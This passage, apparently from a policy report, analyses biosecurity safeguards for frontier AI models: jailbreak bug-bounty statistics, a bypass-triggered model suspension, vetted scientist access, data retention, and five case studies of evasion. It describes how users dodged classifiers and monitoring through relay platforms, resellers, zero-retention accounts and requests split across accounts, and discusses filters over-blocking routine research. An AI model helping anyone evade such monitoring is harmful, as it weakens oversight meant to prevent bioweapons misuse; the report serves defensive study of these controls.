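| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals for the oldest and newest systems mostly overlap. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, so it helps to compare the two counts directly. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together and made about 22% of their attempts on the newer one. If both systems were equally strong, testers would have found about three of the 14 in the newer one on average, with a 15% chance of finding one or none. The newer system may well be stronger, but that chance is too high for these counts to establish it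 firmly. If testers had found one vulnerability in about 560,000 attempts on the newer system, its whole interval would have fallen below the older one's.

There is better evidence for judging an answer together with its question, a change that all three newer systems share. The three systems had a total of eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no stronger than the old system, a result at least that good would occur about 4.5% of the time.

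All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they are not. The final system received its 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. At that pace, many must have been automated or small variations on an idea that had just failed, and these provide much less information than the same number of distinct ideas. Successes also cluster, since someone who finds one weakness can often find a similar one. The real intervals are therefore probably wider than those in the table, though nobody can calculate them without knowing how many people took part and how many distinct approaches they tried.

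Cunningham and colleagues also note that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of any they tested, at 30 hours. But that is the time taken to find the one vulnerability found in it, whereas the minimum for a system with 13 is the fastest of 13 times. The comparison therefore favours systems with fewer discoveries and partly repeats what the counts already show. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-classifier cascade took 33 hours each on average, so the one in the final system was not unusually slow to find.

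### What a successful attacker gets

A jailbreak is less dangerous if it also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a multiple-choice science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. These scores understate the damage, because each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. Measured from that baseline, the model kept about 15% of its ability under the first jailbreak and about half under the second.

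By contrast, the UK institute reports universal jailbreaks that gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails. The two findings are compatible, because the institute was looking for strong attacks, while Cunningham and colleagues measured two they happened to have. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks barely reduce a model's ability, and should not count on that reduction as a layer of protection.

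The most informative test would give the same hazardous questions to the model without guardrails, to the guarded model under its best known jailbreak, and to the strongest downloadable model. The score without guardrails is the most an attacker could gain. The difference between the jailbroken model's score and the downloadable model's score is how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker already had. A jailbreak that lowers a model's performance to the level of the downloadable model adds almost nothing. A science test is a poor substitute for hazardous questions, but researchers can publish the score without revealing anything dangerous.

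### Repairing and testing again

Once testers have found a jailbreak, the developer can add it to the training data, change a threshold or fix the surrounding software. The developer then has to check that the fix works against variations as well as the original wording, that older jailbreaks still fail, and that the filter does not block much more harmless science than before. OpenAI runs regression tests, trying jailbreaks from earlier rounds on each new model. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk, so that a fix need not make the model stricter for everyone.

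Outside testers can repeat a test after release without the developer's help. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested Grok 4.6 again after xAI's initial release, using the benchmark of disguised dangerous tasks and routine research described earlier. The version then available scored well above earlier versions and higher than any other model LatchBio had tested. The score is based on both completing routine tasks and refusing dangerous ones. But the benchmark doesn't include jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how the model would withstand a determined attack.

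A retest should also cover every layer, including those nobody meant to change. GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing between one version and the next, while the classifiers kept working.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 involved cybersecurity, not biology. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

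SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes what followed as improvised. Officials raised their concerns in informal conversations, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, and it also applied to the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Graham Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* (2026) that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public a few days later. The Commerce Department has kept the right to reimpose its restrictions.

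The episode is not evidence of whether Fable's biology filter would have held, because the filters are separate and the UK institute's results show that a single model can be far better defended in biology than in other areas. But it does show what might follow a report of a biological bypass, and how little time a developer might have to respond.

The decision would also be harder in biology. Anthropic could argue that the Amazon finding was less serious than it looked because other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anyone can check that claim in an afternoon by running the models, and can test exploit code on an isolated computer. Nobody can quickly or safely check whether biological instructions would work, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. SecureBio expects dangerous capability in biology to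 emerge gradually, without a single clear threshold. Officials with 90 minutes to act might therefore overreact to an alarming but useless answer, or fail to recognise a dangerous one.

A developer can prepare for jailbreak reports by testing its model without guardrails and the best freely available alternative on the same hazardous questions. It can then estimate within hours how much a newly reported jailbreak adds to what the alternative already provides. It can also prepare a narrower response than a full shutdown, such as sending all biology questions to a weaker model until it fixes the problem. Fable already had such a fallback, though Anthropic would have had to persuade the government that the jailbreak could not bypass that too.

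A severe response to a reported bypass could also discourage testing. If a company expects that one report may cost it weeks of sales, it has a reason to invite fewer outside testers and keep their findings private. SecureBio proposes protecting developers from some legal liability if they submit models to independent tests and act on the results. That would weaken the incentive for secrecy, but it would not protect a company from a three-week suspension of its product. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on what evidence would justify a suspension and what repair would end it.

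## Giving vetted scientists fuller access

A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send a model the same question, and a public filter has little besides the text to tell them apart. Blocking the question obstructs the researcher, but answering it may help the attacker. A developer that knows who is asking can keep the public filter strict and give vetted scientists fuller access through a separate route. BioTIER's middle tier depends on such a route because it covers research that a model should help only verified scientists with.

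Vetting changes three terms in the earlier condition for blocking a request, p × H > (1 − p) × C. It lowers p, the probability that a request is dangerous, and raises C, because a blocked question hinders a working laboratory more than a curious member of the public. Suppose that one flagged request in 5,000 from the public is dangerous, as in the earlier example, but only one in 500,000 from vetted laboratories. To justify blocking the laboratories' requests, a missed danger would have to be about 500,000 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 5,000 times. But H rises too, since a skilled team with good equipment could do more with a dangerous answer than a novice could. Vetting therefore has to lower p a great deal before a developer can safely relax its guardrails.

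OpenAI acknowledged early, in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, that its standard safeguards can cause considerable friction for researchers doing beneficial work. James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA-synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told TIME that such refusals were frustrating but probably right, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хора?*, a Bulgarian account of the magazine's article.

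### Applying for access

OpenAI vets organisations instead of individual scientists. An authorised representative applies, and the organisation then chooses which staff may use the model. At an American university, the head of a laboratory can apply on its behalf. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* warns that this approval does not cover others at the university just because they have a university email address. An organisation is easier to hold responsible than a lone user, and it can supervise its staff in ways that an AI company cannot.

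Applicants for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's series of models for biologists, must first show a government identity document and give basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. OpenAI also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and screens them for legal compliance.

Reviewers then check that the applicant has a legitimate mission in the life sciences and a credible use for the model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers a separate programme for the company's general models, requires the research to fit the institution's mission. A marketing agency that wanted help engineering a virus would presumably fail this check even if its identity documents were in order.

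OpenAI also asks how the organisation governs its staff. It expects channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for oversight. For the general models, the insider controls can include periodic reviews of who has access and, where appropriate, background checks. Finally, OpenAI checks security. The organisation must limit access to people who need it, revoke it promptly when they no longer do, and protect their accounts.

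These criteria concern the institution more than the individual experiment. OpenAI's earlier special access programme listed biosafety controls as one consideration, but none of the published criteria make clear how closely reviewers examine individual projects. A large institute may run hundreds of projects, and good overall governance does not show that each one is safe.

After approval, an owner or administrator at the organisation has to accept the terms and activate access, then give permission to particular users. OpenAI warns that in workspaces where users can hold several roles, switching a permission off in one role does not remove it if another role still grants it. An administrator could easily believe that a departing postdoc had lost access when the postdoc still had it.

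### What changes after approval

Vetted users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the version it released in June 2026, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It still trained the model to refuse malicious requests for meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and it kept the cybersecurity restrictions of the general model, GPT-5.5.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company also ran the model without the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. The primary safeguard was trusted access. This spares scientists false alarms from the monitors, but a user who gets past the model's trained refusals will receive the answer.

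Developers therefore need to test the model's refusals with the classifiers off, as they will be for vetted users. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested hardly ever refused to help with evading DNA-synthesis screening when its classifiers were off. A developer that gave vetted users a similar model would be relying almost entirely on its vetting to prevent misuse.

After granting access, OpenAI looks for misuse using automated classifiers, signals from accounts and organisations, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. Vetting helps because reviewers can compare actual use with an approved purpose. A question about modifying a virus might be routine for a gene-therapy company but odd from a group that said it would analyse cancer genomes. On a public service, reviewers usually have no such description.

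Monitoring may also deter some of the programme's intended customers, since drug companies guard their unpublished work. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, but approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself entitle a customer to zero data retention.

If something looks wrong, OpenAI can add monitoring, ask for an explanation, narrow the access, require the customer to fix a security problem or revoke access. Customers with trusted access to the general models must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion and without a refund, and the terms set out no appeal. Fast suspension is useful when someone may be misusing an account, but a laboratory could also lose a tool mid-project because a reviewer misunderstood its work.

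### OpenAI's route to GPT-Rosalind-6

After it developed the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI created the Life Science Research Special Access Program for select institutions that already had service agreements with it. Institutions had to ask their account representative for an application, and successful applicants got less restricted versions of OpenAI's existing services.

OpenAI introduced GPT‑Rosalind, a dedicated model for life sciences research, on 16 April 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute among the first customers. At first, only American organisations with enterprise contracts could apply. On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and made the GPT‑Rosalind series available to eligible organisations worldwide.

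Organisations now have several possible routes, which differ in the model they lead to:

| Route | Who can apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations, for everyday research | Rosalind 5.5 with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations, for frontier biology | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and, for a limited set of them, GPT-Rosalind-6 |
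| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind without access through the programming interface |

The split between Discovery and Research is sensible because a group that mainly wants help with literature and data analysis does not need the least restricted model. An organisation with Discovery access has to pass another review to move up to Research.

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October. The company had given GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra training in biology, but GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no added training data or fine-tuning. Infobae, reporting on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), gives refusal rates on a test of hazardous biological knowledge:

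| Model | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | 1.8% |

OpenAI made this multiple-choice test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on knowledge that people usually gain only through practice or from colleagues.

GPT-Rosalind-6 and Astra have the same weights, and their scores suggest that they also have about the same knowledge. Counting refusals as wrong answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% of the questions right and Astra got 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. These adjusted figures are approximate, because the scores come from the most common answer in 32 attempts, but they indicate that refusals account for nearly all of the 15-point gap.

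GPT-Rosalind-6 refused about five times as often as its predecessor. OpenAI may have wanted a stricter boundary for a more capable model. The increase could also have come from skipping the extra training that had taught GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse. Neither model's refusal rate shows whether its boundary is in the right place, since some of the questions may be ones that should not be answered even for a vetted laboratory. It would also be useful to test GPT-Rosalind-6 on the Routine tasks that Wintermute and colleagues adapted from published research. OpenAI's ordinary filter blocked 40% of those tasks for GPT-5.5. If GPT-Rosalind-6 still refused many of them, the second route would not be giving vetted scientists the fuller access it was meant to provide.

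Because both products use one set of weights, OpenAI does not have to train a separate biology model each time it improves its general one, and scientists can get the improvement sooner. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that the extra biology training in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had raised the score on a medicinal chemistry test only from 25.1% to 27.5%. With no such training, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 49.6%, compared with 28.9% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the same round of testing. These are OpenAI's own results, but they suggest that vetted scientists now mainly gain permission to use abilities the general model already has.

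That makes the permission system more important. The eligibility rules are the same as for version 5.5, including a separate route for government bodies doing approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness or biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to guide experiments, publications or other important decisions. They can use the model only for internal work, so a company cannot build it into a product that gives outsiders access.

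OpenAI also limits where approved users can use the model. It is available in Codex, the company's coding agent, and in a ChatGPT feature called Work, but not in ordinary chat or on Amazon's cloud platform. Access through the API requires separate approval. In enterprise workspaces, the model is off by default during a two-week preview for administrators, which gives them time to decide who should have access.

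Some biodefence groups can get access without paying. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness and extends access to selected US government bodies and allied partners. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was using the model in its work on vaccines, including for an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine. Other participants are using it for DNA screening.

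### Anthropic's programme with the US government

Anthropic has been slower to open its best models to biologists. It offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists, and a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution can qualify by filling out a verification form, but this verification does not relax the biology guardrails. Researchers in biology and chemistry are still limited to Anthropic's Opus models, and Claude Fable blocks professional biology and drug development.

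Anthropic is setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life sciences professionals fuller access to Mythos-class models, the more restricted family that includes Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants and expected to expand access soon. In the announcement, it did not say how many participants there were, what it had checked, or how it divided the vetting with the government.

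Government agencies could help a lot with vetting, since they may know things about an applicant that a company could never find out. But involving the government could also make a scientist's access depend on foreign policy. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 in June, its order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Many American laboratories employ researchers from other countries, so a similar rule could bar some members of a research team from using a model that their colleagues can use.

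### The burden on small laboratories

Vetting is probably affordable for a large AI developer. If 3,000 organisations applied each year and each application took five hours to review (both figures are invented), the developer would need about eight full-time reviewers, compared with the 200 people needed to read every flag in the earlier example of a public service. Rechecking organisations as their staff and projects change would add to the total.

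Meeting the requirements for access is harder for a small applicant. If an organisation spends 40 hours on the application, the security controls and the internal rules, that is less than three minutes per user for a company with 1,000 users, but a full working day per user for a laboratory with five. The company may already have lawyers, a compliance office and someone responsible for insider threats. In the laboratory, one person may have to do all of this work as well as run the experiments. For the general models, OpenAI also requires most customers to cover certain costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. This may worry a start-up more than it would worry Moderna.

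In response to some of this, OpenAI offers a workspace that it manages for qualified organisations without an enterprise account. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in October 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that small and medium-sized teams, nonprofits and academic groups can also apply to Rosalind Biodefense, and that OpenAI covers their access costs.

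These measures mostly help with money and contracts. A small team still has to show strong governance, and the academic plan is open only to US universities. A university laboratory in Kenya or Brazil may be eligible through the ordinary institutional route, but without the support that an American laboratory gets. An independent researcher with no institution has no obvious way to get access. Some unequal treatment may be unavoidable, because a reviewer in San Francisco can more easily verify a well-known American university than an institute whose records are in another language. But if the extra checks take long enough, vetting will favour institutions for being easy to check rather than for being safe.

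Who should set the terms of access is also disputed. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told TIME that this kind of decision belongs to government, just as society does not let companies decide how much pollution they may put into drinking water. In a separate statement to the magazine about GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI spokesperson said that trusted access lets the company bring more capable systems to verified users sooner while managing the risk, Vesti.bg reports. That is a reasonable defence of having a programme, but it does not answer Leahy's objection to a company setting the terms.

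The companies' commercial interests make the objection stronger. Anthropic plans its own preclinical drug research and has built a physical biology laboratory, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. It could therefore end up deciding whether a competing drug developer may use its strongest model. Anthropic says its drug programmes will focus on areas that traditional companies find financially unattractive, which reduces the conflict but may not remove it. Rejected applicants would have more reason to trust the decision if someone outside the company could review it.

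### Stolen accounts and trusted insiders

A check at admission also does not show who is using an account a year later. If a programme had 20,000 users and each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of having their account stolen, thieves would take over about 20 accounts a year. Most would probably want money or data, but a thief who wanted a biological weapon would get a model with fewer refusals and perhaps no real-time classifier.

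Colleagues may also share an account because approval takes too long or because only one of them has a licence. Even if they mean no harm, the developer no longer knows who asked a question, and its record of normal use becomes less reliable. OpenAI requires customers to manage identities and remove access that people no longer need. The 24-hour reporting rule for its general models helps only after somebody at the organisation suspects a problem, so a thief who goes unnoticed could use a stolen account for much longer.

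An approved user with bad intentions is harder to guard against. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before the evidence could be tested at trial. Someone in his position would probably pass any check of identity, employer or professional purpose.

Vetting can still reduce this risk, because it admits far fewer people. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would try to misuse the model, and that vetting does nothing to identify them. Opening the model to 100 million people would admit about 1,000 such users, while admitting 20,000 scientists would carry about an 18% chance of admitting at least one. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of vetting, since a scientist who tried to misuse the model would probably be much more dangerous than a typical member of the 1,000. However, that scientist would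 have to use the model under a verified name, with colleagues nearby and an employer that has agreed to watch for misuse, which would deter some people from trying.

All this is a fairly good argument for vetted access but a weaker one for removing the classifiers. A developer could instead keep a narrow classifier that blocks only the small part of biology that no vetted laboratory needs help with, and monitor the rest. This classifier would cause fewer false alarms than the public filter and would still obstruct a thief or a malicious insider. It would also serve as a backup if the model's trained refusals failed.

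### Measuring whether vetting works

The simplest measure of usefulness is the time from application to working access, including any wait for an administrator to activate access after approval. The slowest cases matter as well as the typical one. If half of applicants wait a week but a tenth wait six months, that tenth may switch to a competitor's model with weaker guardrails.

The share of applicants admitted is also useful, but only alongside the reasons for rejection. A programme that admits 95% may be attracting well-qualified applicants or barely checking them. Comparing admission rates and waiting times by country and institution size would show whether equally suitable laboratories get equal treatment. These figures would still leave out scientists who looked at the requirements and never applied.

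To measure safety, the developer could report how many admitted organisations had a confirmed incident, how many suspensions followed and how long each incident took to detect. A report of no incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Even with perfect detection, a clean record at 300 organisations would be consistent with a true incident rate of about 1%. The developer would also miss most misuse if it rarely looked for it.

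Developers could test vetting as they test classifiers, by paying people to defeat it. A red team could submit applications from invented companies, or from real ones with an implausible purpose, and count how many are approved. With a customer's agreement, the team could also use an approved account for work outside the account's stated purpose and measure how long the developer takes to respond. Either test would reveal more than a list of requirements, which shows only what reviewers are supposed to check.

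OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how their access programs work in practice. OpenAI describes its requirements in some detail, but its application pages, its help page for GPT-Rosalind and the system card for version 5.5 give no approval times, admission rates or incident counts. Anthropic's announcement says only that the first participants have enrolled. Named customers such as Amgen and Moderna show that large companies can get access. Publishing a few figures, without naming applicants, would let outsiders judge whether small laboratories can too.

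## Covering every product and watching use after release

Vetting protects only the route it covers, and an attacker can try another. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions of Claude Fable as generally available in November 2026, each on five platforms. The biology filter therefore has to work in 15 combinations of model and platform, and in more once differences in customers' settings are counted.

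Engineers have to connect the filtering classifier to each product separately, so a product can be missing it. A new version may also reach some products late, as Anthropic's retuned biology filter did in August. Refusals trained into the model are present in every product that uses it, though a customer who trains the model further can weaken them. Monitoring depends on records of past conversations, which some customers do not allow the developer to keep.

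### Who controls each route

| Deployment configuration | Who runs the safeguards | Who holds the records | Who can cut off a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps for consumers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Anthropic | Anthropic or the customer | Anthropic can suspend the customer, and the customer can remove its own users |
| Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The cloud provider, with Anthropic's software | The cloud provider or the customer | The cloud provider, which issues the credentials |
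| Agents that use tools | Whoever serves the model | The same company, plus the owners of any outside tools | Whoever controls the account the agent works through |
| Customer fine-tuning at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Resellers | The company that supplies the model | The supplier sees one account, and only the reseller knows the users | The supplier can cut off the reseller, and the reseller can cut off a user |

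The consumer app is the simplest case because one company runs both the model and the app. On the programming interface, Anthropic's customer may be a business with thousands of its own users. Anthropic sees the business's requests but may not know who wrote them. It can suspend the whole business, which cuts off many innocent users, or ask the business to find the user misusing the model.

Customers could easily overlook which company handles their data on a cloud platform. Amazon sells Claude through two services. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and processes its data outside Amazon's boundary, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*. On Amazon Bedrock, retained data stays with Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An investigator following a suspect from one service to the other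 would need a different company's records.

Agents spread the evidence of misuse across even more places. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the retention setting of the account it runs through, so two people using it may leave very different records. A classifier can check what the model reads and writes, but not what another program does with the result. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that data sent to an outside tool falls under the retention policy of whoever runs that tool.

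Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a customer's own examples. It can weaken trained refusals, sometimes even when the examples have nothing to do with biology. A classifier that reads text still works on the altered model, but a probe may become less accurate. OpenAI does not offer zero data retention for fine-tuning jobs, so some data remains to investigate. A company hosting thousands of customised models could not pay experts to attack each one, but it could run an automatic refusal test on each before it goes live.

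### Why customers and investigators want different things

Under zero data retention, the developer processes a request and then discards it and the answer. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want this because they have promised to keep their clients' information confidential. Real-time classifiers can still block individual requests, but the developer can no longer go back and read several requests together.

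Suppose a classifier rates 2% of an ordinary biologist's requests as mildly suspicious, and 20% of an attacker's (the figures are invented). One suspicious request is weak evidence of an attack, since there are far more biologists than attackers. Over 50 requests, however, the biologist averages one suspicious request and the attacker averages ten. A rule that flags any account with six or more would catch about 95% of these attackers and only one biologist in 2,000. If the attacker spread the 50 requests evenly over five accounts, the chance of flagging any of them would fall to about 3%, unless the developer could link the accounts.

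A developer could apply that counting rule without storing any conversations. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers even for customers with zero retention, so it can count an account's flags. But without the conversations, it cannot check whether six flagged requests belong to one project, or run a better classifier over last month's traffic. Those are the more serious losses in biology, where each request may have an innocent explanation.

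Anthropic decided it needed records of how its strongest models are used, so it keeps traffic from Fable and every other Mythos-class model for 30 days, on every platform. By default, no employee can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it.

Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that the companies would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Anthropic had warned that the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI continued to offer zero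 retention to eligible customers.

The 30-day period is a compromise, and Help Net Security points out that Anthropic never argued for that exact number. If a novice spread 50 questions evenly over six months, a 30-day period would cover only about eight of them at a time.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic proposes to keep the records but let the customer hold them. It announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how conversations can go into the customer's own cloud storage, under encryption keys the customer controls. Automated systems then search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials.

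When the software finds something, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), so the team must look up the conversations in its own storage. Anthropic also receives an alert, but Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the company cannot see the related data. He described the checks as occasional 15-minute scans. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window, so it is hard to judge how far apart an attacker would need to space requests to avoid detection.

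The public beta began on 23 November on Anthropic's platform, Google Cloud and both of Amazon's services, and Microsoft's Foundry will follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for their storage. More than 100 customers advised on the design, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. Their involvement shows that large, regulated firms want such a product, but the beta is too new for anyone to know how much misuse the system catches.

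In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications. It can withdraw this permission, and real-time classifiers still apply. But Fable has had less monitoring over time than Anthropic's other models at some of its largest customers, even though Anthropic thought Fable needed it most.

The design works best when the customer is a victim, such as a bank whose password somebody has stolen. The bank will want to know, and its security staff can probably recognise the signs, though they may be less able to judge a question about virology. The design is weakest when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert then goes to the people under suspicion. Anthropic would know that something had happened but would have to decide whether to suspend the account without reading the conversation.

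OpenAI's version has much the same weakness. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that tells OpenAI the category and severity of a problem without showing it any of the content. OpenAI can act on that signal, and a customer who disagrees with the action can share the conversation as part of an appeal. OpenAI also reserves the right to retain and read a particular customer's flagged content to investigate a severe risk. It must first tell that customer in writing, which is fair but also warns a dishonest customer about the investigation.

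### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of what monitoring after release finds. It includes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. In all five, users or their suppliers had evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic says it does not claim they intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries.

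One investigation began in May 2026, when the biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would have given a virus new properties. The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but the combination of the research and the military setting worried Anthropic enough to look further. Investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, disguised their location, and used a zero-retention service to hide what they asked.

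Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relay networks, and notified government authorities and the other AI developers affected. The operator was back within days. It later changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code. Anthropic also found that Claude had helped edit the research results, so the project had evidently gone beyond a proposal.

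In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so all the exchanges took place on two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mostly clerical.

A third account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifier let this through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, though the knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

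The other two cases involved toxins, in research the scientists described as largely therapeutic. One scientist asked Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier barely interfered, as Anthropic intended, because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules.

### What the cases show about detection

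The blocked grant application shows why a developer should sometimes investigate a successful block. If Anthropic had only counted blocks, it would have recorded one more success and missed the platform behind the application. In the reseller and toxin cases, the text alone contained little to justify intervention by the classifier. Evidence about the account was more informative, such as the reseller's randomly generated email address and its use of the same proxies as accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

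The retention policy also has a gap, because the 30-day rule covers only Fable and Mythos, while the cases all involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic chose not to impose a similar rule on its latest Opus model. Opus 5 also receives the biology questions that Fable blocks. A scientist with dual-use work could therefore get substantial help from Opus 5 and, on a zero-retention account, leave no conversations to review.

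These five cases can't be used to estimate how many Anthropic missed. The company chose them as notable examples, and they support its argument for keeping records and vetting users. Evading a regional ban also leaves traces that other misuse does not, so a scientist doing the same work in a permitted country, on an account in their own name, would have given investigators much less to notice.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This suggests that an alarming affiliation usually has a harmless explanation, but the search covered only users whom Anthropic could already connect to those institutions.

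A developer could estimate how many worrying projects it misses by comparing two independent detection methods. Suppose classifier alerts lead to 20 such projects and a separate search of account records finds 15, with five on both lists. The search found a quarter of the classifier's projects, so it probably found about a quarter of all worrying projects, which suggests a total of 60. The two methods together found 30, which suggests they missed another 30. The estimate would be too low if both methods tended to find the same conspicuous projects, and it would leave out any project that neither could detect.

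### Maintenance after launch

Anthropic's risk report lists threat intelligence and rapid response as safeguards alongside the classifiers. Both depend on people continuing this work after a model launches, when they usually have a newer model to work on too.

Threat intelligence means investigating who is misusing the model and how. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* explains that leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators ban the accounts and use what they learn to improve the safeguards. In cybersecurity, for example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned over a year, then updated its classifiers and probes to look for the riskiest behaviour it found.

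That feedback is harder to get from customers who keep their own records, because Anthropic may not train classifiers on data held under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Two signs that threat intelligence is weakening are that nearly all leads come from a single source and that banned operators return sooner each time. Anthropic could track how long they typically take to return, which was a few days in the platform case.

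When somebody reports a bypass, the developer has to find out which products it affects, repair them and check whether anyone used it earlier. That check depends on how long conversations are kept. If a jailbreak circulated privately for 90 days, a 30-day archive would cover only the final third of that time, and a zero-retention account would have no conversations to search. If the developer fixes its own app in two days but a cloud partner takes two weeks, attackers can use the bypass through the partner for those two weeks. The developer should therefore measure its repair time by the slowest platform, and treat a lengthening delay, or an old bypass that starts working again, as a warning.

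Each new model may need its own probe and thresholds, even when nobody has reported a problem, and older versions still need theirs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out 83 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 70 days later. If the flag rate suddenly jumps or falls on release day while the users stay the same, that suggests the thresholds no longer fit. Retiring an old model may not solve the problem, because its users can switch to another one. When Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4, the researcher planning virus experiments moved to Haiku 4.5.

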